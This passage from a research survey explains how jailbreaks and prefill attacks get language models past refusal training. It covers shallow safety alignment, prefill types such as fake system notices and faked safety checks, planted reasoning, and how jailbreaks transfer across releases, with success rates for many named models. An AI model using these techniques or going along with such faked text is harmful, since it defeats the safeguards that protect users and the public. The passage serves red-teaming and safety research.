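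An attack can suppress the refusal direction without changing the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues studied an adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text that made the small Qwen 1.8B Chat model answer harmful requests. On 128 such requests, the model's activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction, both with no suffix and with a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, the activations looked much like those for harmless requests. The parts of the model that contribute most to the refusal direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This is direct evidence of suppression, but only for one suffix on one model, and the suffix involved neither role-play nor authority.

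Some jailbreaks may suppress refusal even when the model still registers that a request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) suggests this, having found that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and that the two are only weakly related in some layers. Rewording a request can also suppress refusal. In *Question, Then Affirm* (2026), a model refused a statement but did not refuse the same content when it came as a question followed by an affirmation. Restoring the internal difference between the two versions brought refusal back in 12 of 13 such cases. This shows that refusal can depend on the form of a request as well as its meaning, as mismatched generalization predicts. It does not show how common such failures are, because the 13 cases were selected for failed refusal.

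### Several routes past refusal

If every jailbreak worked by suppressing one direction in the same way, a detector trained on some attacks should recognize the others. Kirch and colleagues tested this with 10,800 jailbreak attempts built from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from a prompt's activations whether the jailbreak will succeed. On the kinds of attack used in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models and more than 80% of the time for three of them.

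Kirch and colleagues then trained the probes while leaving out one of the ten most successful attacks at a time. For four of the models, the probes' average accuracy on the omitted attack fell to between 41% and 64%, when guessing would give about 50%. For Ministral, the averages ranged from 74% to 79%. The researchers describe Ministral as a model without safety training, but it is unclear why that would make attacks look more alike.

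This suggests that different attacks work in different ways, though Kirch and colleagues note that a shared feature could exist in a form their probes could not detect. Their result is also compatible with a single refusal direction. They looked for the features of a prompt that lead to success, while Arditi and colleagues looked for the state that produces a refusal, and many different features could weaken that same state.

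Role-play seems to have an effect of its own that a stronger push to refuse does not cancel. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes attempts to stop role-play attacks by strengthening the refusal direction. This helped only partly on Falcon-Mamba-7B, and on Mistral-7B it raised the attack's success rate from 63.5% to 78%. Removing a separate direction for the persona barely helped Falcon-Mamba by itself, but doing both cut the attack's success rate on that model to 17.5%. The same combination was less effective on Mistral, where it lowered the success rate from 86% to 51% in a different setup.

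Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, suggest what that effect might be. They had three open-weight models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the activations with those of the models' normal assistant character. They subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction that measures how assistant-like a model is at a given moment. Pushing a model away from the assistant end made it more willing to take on another identity, and pushing it towards that end made persona jailbreaks less successful. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant character. Refusing is part of that character, so a model that has moved far enough into another role may become less likely to refuse.

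Refusal may involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found a different direction for each. Yet strengthening any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. A developer who simply strengthens refusal will therefore probably cause more needless refusals.

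### Does reasoning before answering help?

A reasoning model has time to notice a trick before it answers, so one might expect it to be harder to jailbreak. The evidence is mixed even for a single model. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and three groups of researchers have compared the two:

| Test of Qwen3-8B | Effect of turning reasoning on |
|---|---|
| Two attacks that hide a harmful request among other tasks | Attack success fell by about 17 to 18 points |
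| 2,000 harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection | Harmful answers rose from 35.4% to 41.4% |
| A comparison of defenses that use example conversations | Safety score fell from 75.6% to 52.0% |

*Safety in Batches?* (2026) reported the improvement, *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reported the rise in harmful answers, and *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) reported the fall in the safety score. These results could all be correct, because the papers used different requests, attacks and judges. But with results this mixed, we can't simply say that reasoning makes this model safer.

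Model size doesn't reliably predict whether reasoning makes a model safer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* found the biggest increase in harmful answers, from 30.9% to 41.5%, in the largest Qwen3 model it tested, which has 32 billion parameters. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models less safe but mid-sized ones safer. Newer models may use their reasoning better. In a 2026 test of one fixed jailbreak on 23 models, reasoning usually helped, though not in every model.

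Reasoning could fail to help because the model doesn't recognize the trick. In *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026), models were slightly worse at detecting attack prompts with reasoning on. However, they had only a small reasoning budget, and detecting an attack when asked to is a different task from resisting one.

Perhaps more often, the model identifies the request as harmful and answers anyway. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examined models given extra reasoning training on harmless material such as mathematics and code. Attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time before that training and between 60% and 95% of the time afterwards. Some of these models reasoned their way into complying, and in more than 85% of those cases the reasoning trace correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes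 related work by Yin and colleagues, who measured how strongly poorly aligned reasoning models tended towards refusal at each point in the trace. In many of them, this tendency stayed strong for most of the trace, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer.

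## How a prefilled answer skips the refusal

With a prefill, the attacker writes the beginning of a harmful answer, and the model continues from there, past the point where it would normally have refused. An attacker who uses a role-play prompt or a false claim of authority still has to get the model to begin the answer itself.

A few supplied words can prevent a refusal even though the harmful request is still visible to the model. The best-known explanation comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They found that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment.

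### Measuring how deep refusal training goes

Qi and colleagues compared two chat models, from the Llama 2 and Gemma families, with the base models behind them. They took 330 harmful requests and had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then gave the chat model and its base model the same request and the same harmful answer up to some token, and measured how differently the two models predicted the next token. Their measure was the KL divergence,

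$$D_k = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{P_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where *x* is the request, *y<sub>&lt;k</sub>* is the harmful answer before position *k*, and the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. It is zero when both models give every token the same probability, and it grows as their predictions move apart.

In an invented example, there are only two possible tokens, one that continues a harmful answer and one that refuses. At the first position, the base model assigns them probabilities of 80% and 20%, while the chat model assigns 1% and 99%, a divergence of about 1.5. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities are 90% and 10% for the base model and 88% and 12% for the chat model. The divergence is then only about 0.002, so refusal training makes almost no difference at that point.

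The real models showed the same pattern, with the chat model's predictions diverging from its base model's much more over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted the next token much as the base model would, and the base model had not been trained to refuse.

Another experiment reversed the situation by giving base models the opening of a refusal. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with one of two phrases in 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried five such openings on the base models:

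| Base model | Harmful answers with no opening supplied | With a refusal opening supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 68.6% | 2.1% to 16.4%, depending on the wording |
| Gemma-7B | 85.4% | 1.0% to 14.1%, depending on the wording |

Pretraining already teaches a base model how to continue a refusal, so a base model given the first few words of one looks almost as safe as a chat model. Refusal training can therefore score well on safety tests just by teaching the model to start a refusal.

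Further training can also undo refusal most easily at these same few tokens. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, its predictions changed most at the start of the answer. After six small updates, its rate of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Llama 2 and the first Gemma are old models, and refusal training does not have to be this shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard preference training with a staged version, which suppressed harmful text nearly three times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports that after a model was trained to reason about safety, the divergence stayed high well into the answer.

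### Why the change stays near the start

Part of the reason is that the training examples contain few answers that go wrong and then recover. Qi and colleagues point out that a person writing examples would not naturally begin with bomb-making instructions and then decline to continue. Reinforcement learning has a similar gap, because it scores answers that the model writes itself. A model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never produces a half-finished harmful answer, so there are almost none to penalize.

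Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on how training adjusts the weights. When an example contains a certain token, training raises that token's score in proportion to

$$1 - p$$

where *p* is the probability the model already gives it. Suppose the first token of a refusal has a probability of 0.02 and a later one has 0.95. The push on the first is 0.98 and the push on the later one is 0.05, so nearly all the learning happens at the start.

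Lyu and colleagues prove a version of this for a base model that becomes almost certain of each token once an answer is under way. Real models are less certain. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they found that the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening of an answer, but they describe values around one half as already high for ordinary prose. At a probability of one half, the push from training is also about one half, which is weaker than at the start but far from zero. Their argument is therefore better at explaining why training favors the first tokens than why later ones would hardly change.

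In the same measurements, the probability rose in harmful answers as well as in refusals. A base model tends to continue whatever kind of answer has begun. To test whether this tendency could be a weakness later in an answer, Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage partway through a refusal. The models could switch to a harmful answer even after many tokens of refusing. Protecting only the opening would therefore not be enough, because an attacker who controls the answer can add text anywhere in it.

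### Starting the answer at token *k* + 1

Normally the model produces the first token of its answer from the request alone:

$$y_1 \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x)$$

The symbol ~ means that the software picks the token at random according to those probabilities. In a prefill attack, the attacker fixes the first *k* tokens, written *ŷ<sub>1:k</sub>*, and the first token the model produces is

$$y_{k+1} \sim P_M(\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

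With a prefilled answer, the model no longer chooses tokens 1 to *k*, so it does not matter how improbable refusal training has made them. The request *x* and the weights are unchanged.

The cake model shows how large the effect can be. These numbers are invented. Suppose that, when someone asks for a cake recipe, the model begins a compliant answer 1% of the time, and that it finishes 90% of the answers it begins that way. If an answer that opens with a refusal never turns into a recipe, then the chance of getting one is

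$$0.01 \times 0.90 = 0.009$$

or 0.9%. A user who supplies the compliant opening skips the 1% step, and the chance becomes 90%.

Now suppose the developer trains the model until it begins a compliant answer only once in 10,000 attempts. Direct requests then succeed 0.009% of the time, a hundred times less often than before, but an attacker who prefills the opening still succeeds 90% of the time. A developer who tested only direct requests would greatly overestimate the improvement in safety.

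In real models, a prefill usually raises the success rate by less than this. Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the first tokens of a harmful answer and let it continue. The model produced harmful answers 42.1% of the time with five tokens and only 57.0% with 40. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) found an average success rate of 49.6% across five models with prefills of 5 to 25 tokens.

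An attacker who cannot write the opening of the model's answer can try to make the model write it. Automated searches for adversarial suffixes, the mostly meaningless strings described earlier, usually look for one that makes the model likely to begin by agreeing. The rules that Wei and colleagues added to ban the usual wording of a refusal also affect the first few tokens. Repeating a request can work for a similar reason, because random token choices occasionally produce an opening that isn't a refusal.

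### What happens inside the model

In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked the internal activity of small open-weight models token by token through a prefill. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to write. They built a refusal signal from words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and a harmfulness signal from words such as "illegal" and "dangerous". They set zero on each signal to the average for harmless prompts.

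Both signals weakened as the prefill went on. By its end, the refusal signal had fallen to about the level for harmless prompts, but the harmfulness signal was still above it and remained detectable while the model wrote the rest of the answer. Yang and colleagues call this refusal-state erosion. When they artificially restored the refusal signal, attacks succeeded much less often, which suggests that losing the signal helps cause the harmful answer.

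The model therefore seems to still represent the harmfulness internally even though it doesn't refuse, which fits the earlier finding that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that the internal signs of harmfulness grow stronger as a harmful answer gets longer. These signs are hard to detect at the answer's ordinary tokens, but they become clear if someone inserts the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Refusal training has its strongest effect just after that marker.

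### Fifty models and 23 kinds of prefill

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues published what was then the largest study of prefill attacks, covering 50 open-weight models from six developers. They used 179 requests from ClearHarm, a collection of requests meant to be unambiguously harmful.

The study used 23 kinds of prefill. Some were simple agreements to help, while others imitated a system notice, cited an invented scholarly source or began a list of instructions. Each request had five versions of each kind, or 115 prefills. The abliterated Gemma 3 model wrote most of them, and short programs made the rest by scrambling its text, for example by reversing the letters in each word. With 179 requests, this produced more than 20,000 answers per model.

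One of the two judges, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, graded each answer from 0 to 5 on how much it would help someone do harm, and only a 4 or 5 reached the threshold of 0.8. The other, Qwen3Guard, classified each answer as harmful or not. The baseline of 115 attempts without a prefill separates the prefill's contribution to an attack's success from that of repeated asking.

The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer from six of the largest models:

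| Model | No prefill, 115 attempts | Best kind of prefill, 5 versions | Any of the 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (0528 update) | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120b, with its reasoning left empty | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |

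Prefills raised DeepSeek-R1's compliance only slightly because it already complied so often without them. Their effect is much clearer in Kimi-K2-Thinking, which rarely complied without a prefill.

Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted prefills best, but its lead depends partly on the rule that both judges had to agree. The most effective kind of prefill succeeded on 87.7% of requests when judged by gpt-oss-safeguard alone and 97.2% when judged by Qwen3Guard alone. The most effective kind may have differed between the judges, and they may have marked different answers as harmful. Even so, both rates are far enough above 32.4% that 32.4% should not be read as the share of requests on which this model can do any harm.

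Larger models were generally no harder to attack with prefills. The Llama 3 family shows why this could be easy to miss:

| Model | No prefill, 115 attempts | Any of the 115 prefills |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 93.3% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 81.0% | 98.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 67.0% | 97.2% |

The larger models refused more reliably when the testers only repeated the request, but that advantage almost disappeared once the testers wrote the opening of the answer. One would expect this if the larger models' better refusals depended mostly on the first few tokens. In one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, larger models did worse, with attack success rates rising from 69.8% at 4 billion parameters to 84.4% at 235 billion. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the model's architecture may be responsible, but three models are too few to tell.

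### Which openings work

A generic promise to help was among the weakest prefills, succeeding on 19.6% of requests on average across the six models. Promises that mentioned the subject of the request reached 47.1%. The most successful prefills imitated a system notice approving the request and reached 73.7%. Invented citations and the beginnings of step-by-step instructions both reached about 67%. Prefills that broke up the text with punctuation, emojis or reversed words did poorly.

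Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, also found that a generic opening is a weak attack. One fixed opening raised Llama-3.1-8B's rate of harmful answers on three sets of harmful requests from 13% to 20%, from 5% to 10% and from 7% to 11%.

After a generic promise to help, the model can still object to the request or offer safer advice. An unfinished sentence about the subject has fewer natural continuations, and most of them contain what the attacker wants. Simulated system text may work better still because it also gives the model a reason to comply, much like the false claims of authority in the previous section. The study did not test these explanations directly.

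A fixed opening can still be effective, as FAR.AI's later attack on Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. The opening's content and how well it suits the model seem to matter more than whether the attacker rewrites it for each request.

### The effect on maths and science scores

Struppek and colleagues tested whether prefills made models less capable. They gave three models the same 23 kinds of prefill, adapted to harmless questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

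How much ability a model lost to prefilling depended on whether it could still reason. Both Qwen3-Next models kept most of their ability, apart from some losses on the science questions and with prefills that disrupted the text. For gpt-oss-120b, the prefills also skipped the reasoning trace, and almost every kind lowered its MATH-500 score, normally 96.2%, by 10 to 54 percentage points. Simulated system text lowered it by 17.4 points. On GPQA Diamond, where the model normally scored 70.3%, its score fell by an average of 14.8 points.

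Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests need only facts, so an attacker may not care if the model's reasoning is lost. That is plausible for a question with a textbook answer, but less so for planning an unfamiliar synthesis or finding the mistake in a failed one.

GPT-5.2 also compared the detail and clarity of prefilled answers with those of answers from abliterated copies of the same models. For gpt-oss-120b, it preferred the prefilled answer 86.9% of the time. For the Qwen3-Next models, it preferred the abliterated copy's answer 85.8% of the time for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. Changing the weights may therefore give an attacker better answers than prefilling, depending on the model.

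### Prefilling a reasoning model

An attacker can prefill a reasoning model's reasoning trace or its final answer, and Struppek and colleagues mainly prefilled the trace. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models often wrote the harmful material in the trace and then refused in the final answer. The testers counted these responses as successful attacks because the material was usually well organized, often as numbered steps or working code. In an app that hides the reasoning, the user would see only the refusal, but anyone running the model locally can read the trace too.

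OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was much harder to attack this way. When the 115 prefills were tried in its reasoning trace, only 25% of requests got a harmful answer from at least one of them. The model usually wrote a short explanation of why the request was not allowed and then refused. If a prefill only starts the reasoning, the model can still assess the request afterwards, and gpt-oss has evidently learned to do this.

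Struppek and colleagues then left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer. For every request, at least one prefill produced a harmful answer. Even without a prefilled answer, emptying the reasoning raised the rate of harmful answers from 0.6% to 29.6% over 115 attempts. Much of this model's protection seems to depend on the reasoning that comes before the answer.

The same trick was less effective on some other models. Qwen3-2507 and Qwen3-Next usually kept reasoning after the marker that was supposed to end it. With DeepSeek-R1, skipping the reasoning lowered the success rate of the best kind of prefill from 96.1% to 66.5%.

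In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) tested planted reasoning and a prefilled answer separately, using 100 harmful requests and three models, of which only DeepSeek V4 Flash is open-weight. An uncensored model wrote a harmful plan for each request, and they planted it as the target model's own reasoning. Only DeepSeek's API had a field for reasoning, so for the other two models they put imitation reasoning at the start of the answer.

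| What the attacker supplied | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Reasoning only | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Generic answer opening | 19% | 78% | 1% |
| Answer opening about the request | 56% | 83% | 1% |
| Reasoning and generic opening | 65% | 99% | 1% |
| Reasoning and opening about the request | 76% | 97% | 0% |

The planted plans had no effect alone but made the answer openings much more effective. Brůna and colleagues attribute this to where each text ended. The plans ended with a complete sentence, so many continuations were natural, including a refusal. The answer openings stopped partway through a sentence, and the easiest way to finish it was to comply. This also fits shallow alignment, since a model that has just finished reasoning is at the start of its answer, where refusal training is strongest.

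Struppek and colleagues had much more success with prefilled reasoning alone, but their attack was different. They started the reasoning, let the model continue it, and counted harmful material that appeared in the reasoning.

Claude Haiku 4.5 shows that a system can accept prefills and still resist them. However, Anthropic ran the model on its own servers, so the test cannot show how much of this resistance comes from the weights. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged all the answers, including its own. A person rescored the results from one of its attacks and agreed with the model's judgments in 92% of cases.

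Reasoning models can also struggle to recover from their own bad reasoning. *Self-ReSET* (2026) prefilled three small models with the beginnings of their own unsafe reasoning. Qwen3-8B's safety score was 7.5 with the shortest excerpt and 2.8 with the full text. Longer excerpts did not always lower the scores, but without extra training, none of the three models scored above 18 at any length.

### A safety check already passed

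Some reasoning models begin by briefly assessing whether the request is allowed. Struppek and colleagues noticed this in gpt-oss-120b when they read its answers to borderline requests outside their test set. They then wrote a prefill that imitated the assessment and stated that the request was safe, and adapted it to each request.

This worked on 92.2% of requests, about as well as the best prefill with the reasoning left empty. The model could still reason about how to answer, but it no longer first decided whether to answer. Its abilities also suffered much less, with scores falling by 4.8 percentage points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. The harmful answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the ordinary prefills.

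The cake model can show why this might work. Suppose it has learned to begin by writing down whether a request is for a cake recipe, and to refuse if it is. An ordinary prefill starts the answer as if a recipe will follow, but the model may still do its check and refuse. Now suppose a user supplies a finished check, in the model's usual style, that concludes the request is for bread. After a passed check, the model would normally write the recipe. The software doesn't mark the check as written by someone else, and it would be unusual for the model to repeat it.

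The style probably matters too, as it did for the fake reasoning in Ye and colleagues' experiments. If a check isn't in the model's usual wording, the model may assess it as another claim instead of treating it as work it has already done.

Qwen3-Next Thinking was more resistant to this approach. A prefill that imitated the model's own reasoning about harm succeeded on 54.8% of requests, compared with 32.4% for the best general-purpose prefill. Ending the reasoning immediately afterwards raised the success rate to 83.8%, presumably because the model could no longer reconsider.

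A faked safety check does not defeat every model. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) describes a model trained to plan an answer and then check it for safety. Text imitating the start of this process lowered the model's safety score by only 3.68% on average. A check of the planned answer may be harder to fake than a check of the request, because the model already has the harmful content to assess.

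Some closed models can also detect that someone has altered their earlier answers. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues prefilled Claude Opus 4.5 with choices that went against its usual preferences. When asked, the model identified 9% to 35% of these as not its own, with no false alarms. Models also often returned to their usual choice without mentioning the change. Style mismatches mainly affected whether a model noticed the prefill, while preference mismatches mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. If the same is true of harmful requests, copying a model's style would help an attacker avoid detection, but the model might still return to a refusal.

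### Limits of the 50-model study, and signs of progress

Most of the harmful requests in the study were general questions that needed little reasoning. Struppek and colleagues expect prefills to work on more specialized requests too, but they did not test this and say the success rate and quality of the answers could differ. They also relied on AI judges, and when they read a sample of the results themselves, they found a few errors in both directions, but not enough to change the overall pattern.

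Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Struppek and colleagues expect most of them to be, because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. There is some reason for doubt, because gpt-oss-120b became less accurate on difficult harmless questions when the prefill skipped its reasoning.

The study probably understates the danger, because it used custom prefills on only two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-Next Thinking. Both were easier to attack with these than with general-purpose prefills in their reasoning, and the same might have been true of the other models.

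Struppek and colleagues also report progress in newer models. Qwen3-Next Thinking resisted general-purpose prefills better than earlier models, and gpt-oss resisted most of those placed in its reasoning. An attacker who first studied how either model reasons could overcome much of that resistance. Prefills still succeeded almost every time against two later releases from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

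## Why a known jailbreak still works on the next release

A jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on the next release, even though the new release has new weights. A jailbreak made for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked on every request when Struppek and colleagues tried it on V4-Pro. But most attacks made for one generation of Google's Gemma models failed on the others.

### Measuring transfer

Researchers can record how well attacks carry over in a transfer matrix, a table with one row and one column for each model. Each entry is

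$$T[i,j] = \frac{\text{attacks made for model } i \text{ that succeed on model } j}{\text{all attacks made for model } i}$$

Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, numbers the models in order of release. Each entry measures the success of attacks from model *i* on model *j*. This is forward transfer when *i* is smaller than *j* (old attacks on a newer model) and backward transfer when *i* is larger (new attacks on an older model).

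The two versions of the cake model make a small example. The story about a baker and an apprentice, written for version 1, got 190 recipes out of 200 from version 1 and 160 out of 200 from version 2. Suppose a tester also writes a new story for version 2 and tries it on both:

| | Tried on version 1 | Tried on version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks made for version 1 | 95% | 80% |
| Attacks made for version 2 | 60% | 90% |

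Forward transfer (old attacks working on newer models) is 80%, and backward transfer (new attacks working on older models) is 60%. Mitra interprets high forward transfer as a sign that safety improvements were superficial, and high backward transfer as a sign that the new attacks exploit an old weakness.

A low forward entry can be misleading because *T* counts every attack made for the old model, including those that never worked on it. If only 20 of 200 attacks worked on version 1 and the same 20 still work on version 2, forward transfer is 10%, even though the developer has fixed none of them. Each forward entry therefore needs to be compared with *T[i,i]*, the success rate on the original model. For the V3.2 jailbreak, only the forward figure of 100% is public.

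### A shared base model

A developer can build a new release by training an existing base model further or by pretraining a new one. If weaknesses come from the base model, old jailbreaks should be more likely to work on a release that reuses it.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 small models. An open research project had pretrained the base models, each with a billion parameters, on 25 different collections of text. Each collection had three base models, which differed only in the random seed that set their starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave every base model the same chat and refusal training twice, changing only the order of the examples. They then tried 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each on every finished model and compared how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

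| What two models had in common | Correlation between their weaknesses | Best attack template was the same |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The same text, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
| Neither the text nor the pretraining run | 0.779 | – |

For models from the same pretraining run, refusal rates rose and fell together from prompt to prompt, with a correlation very close to 1. Sharing only the training text made little difference, so common training data seems a weak explanation for why two models are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. The text mattered more for how easy a model was to jailbreak overall, accounting for about half of the variation.

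Sharing a pretraining run matters more than sharing a seed. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run from its original seed on their own hardware, the new models were barely more similar to the original than models from other seeds were. Tiny differences in computation had added up to a different set of weaknesses.

Despite these results, the strongest attacks lost little of their power on a model from a new pretraining run. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on another. The prompts worked 93% as often on a model pretrained separately on the same text, and 92% as often when the text also differed. The single best template usually changed between models, but a template that was strong on one was generally strong on the next.

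All these models had the same architecture and refusal training, but developers usually change both between releases. Chang and colleagues also counted any answer that was not a refusal as a successful jailbreak, even if it gave no harmful help. A shared pretraining run probably cannot explain the DeepSeek case, because the company pretrained V4-Pro as a new model.

### Similar internal representations

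Two models with different weights can organize language similarly. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether that similarity predicts which jailbreaks work on both models.

They measured it with 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others whose activations were closest to it inside a model. They then checked how far two models agreed about these neighbors:

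$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

*G* is the set of all neighbor pairs in one model, and *G′* is the set in the other. If the two models share 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbors, there are 150 distinct neighbors per prompt, so *m* is 50/150, or about 0.33. Because the prompts are harmless, *m* does not directly measure refusal.

Angell and colleagues combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests and tried the resulting 10,329 attacks on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They checked how well an attack's average score on one model predicted whether it would work on another at least once in ten attempts. The prediction was always good for models with very similar representations, but ranged from poor to good for less similar ones. Similar representations therefore seem sufficient but not necessary for two models to share weaknesses.

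A correlation like this could have another cause, such as the same company having trained both models. Angell and colleagues therefore deliberately made models more similar. They trained three models to imitate how a model from another family answered 52,000 harmless instructions. In one case, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Attacks that worked well on the imitator then became more likely to work on the model it imitated, even though the imitation training included none of that model's answers to harmful requests.

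The imitated model had not changed, so the imitator had become a better guide to weaknesses that were already there. A developer that trains a new model on its predecessor's answers might therefore pass on some weaknesses, even if all those answers are harmless. The experiment did not test this directly, because it used attacks from the imitator on the original, while an old jailbreak used on a new release would transfer from the predecessor to the model trained on its answers.

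### Abilities that every release keeps

A jailbreak can also survive because it exploits abilities that developers want every model to have, such as role-play and following detailed instructions. Developers are unlikely to train away these abilities, which usually improve from one release to the next. A jailbreak that relies on them can work on both the old and new models even if the two share no weights.

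If this explanation is right, readable jailbreaks should also work across companies, and *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026) gives some evidence that they do. It describes an automated method that tries a set of known jailbreaks on one model, learns which work best and uses those on another. Jailbreaks chosen on Google's small Gemma 3 4B succeeded about 82% of the time on Gemma 3 27B. Jailbreaks also transferred between Gemma 3 4B and Alibaba's much larger Qwen2.5-72B.

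*REPRO* (2026), which describes another automated attack, reports that attacks found for xAI's Grok-2 often worked on Grok-3 and Grok-4.1 with few changes. It suggests that updates block particular attacks but leave a shared weakness in place. That is plausible, but the paper does not measure how often the attacks carried over.

Finally, the developer may never have tried the old jailbreak on the new model. This can be true alongside any of the other causes. A jailbreak might survive because the models have similar weights or abilities, and go unfixed because nobody tested it.

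### DeepSeek from R1 to V4-Pro

DeepSeek's models have done badly in jailbreak tests since January 2025, when researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania ran an automated jailbreaking program against DeepSeek-R1. They used 50 harmful requests chosen at random from HarmBench, and the program got the model to answer all of them. The whole assessment cost less than $50. OpenAI's o1 blocked most of the attacks.

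The 50 prompts in this test were harmful requests, and the program searched for a jailbreak for each one. Fortune (2025) incorrectly described them as common jailbreak prompts. The result shows that R1 was weak against an automated search, but not that any jailbreak already in circulation worked on it.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tested three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them was R1-0528, an update of R1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it still answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique. The American models in the comparison answered 8%.

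*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) explains that CAISI ran the DeepSeek weights on its own computers. The 94% therefore reflects the model without any filters DeepSeek might use. The American group included GPT-5 and Opus 4, whose weights are not public and which may have had filters in place, so some of the gap between 94% and 8% could come from filters rather than better refusal training. The group also included the open-weight gpt-oss, but the 8% covers all the American models together.

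V4-Pro's 100% in May 2026 came from a third attack, the jailbreak for V3.2. The scores of 100%, 94% and 100% don't establish a trend, because the attacks, requests and judges all changed. The three tests show that each model had a weakness an attacker could find with little effort. To find out whether one weakness lasted, testers had to use the same attack on several releases.

### One prompt on 23 models

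In September 2025, a researcher built a universal jailbreak by combining published techniques, including a claim of authority, a fictional setting and a separate persona. Getting it to work reliably on the first model took two to three hours. The researcher later tried the same prompt unchanged on 23 models from seven companies.

The test used the same 179 ClearHarm requests as the February prefill study. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Only a score of 1 counted as a success, so an answer that was harmful but incomplete counted as a failure. Each model was run through the requests once in each setting.

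Every DeepSeek model in the test, including R1-0528 and V4-Pro, gave harmful help on about 100% of requests. V4-Pro came out after the researcher had finished the prompt, so this is a case of forward transfer. Other companies' models had changed much more:

| Model | Success with little or no reasoning | Success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |
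| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

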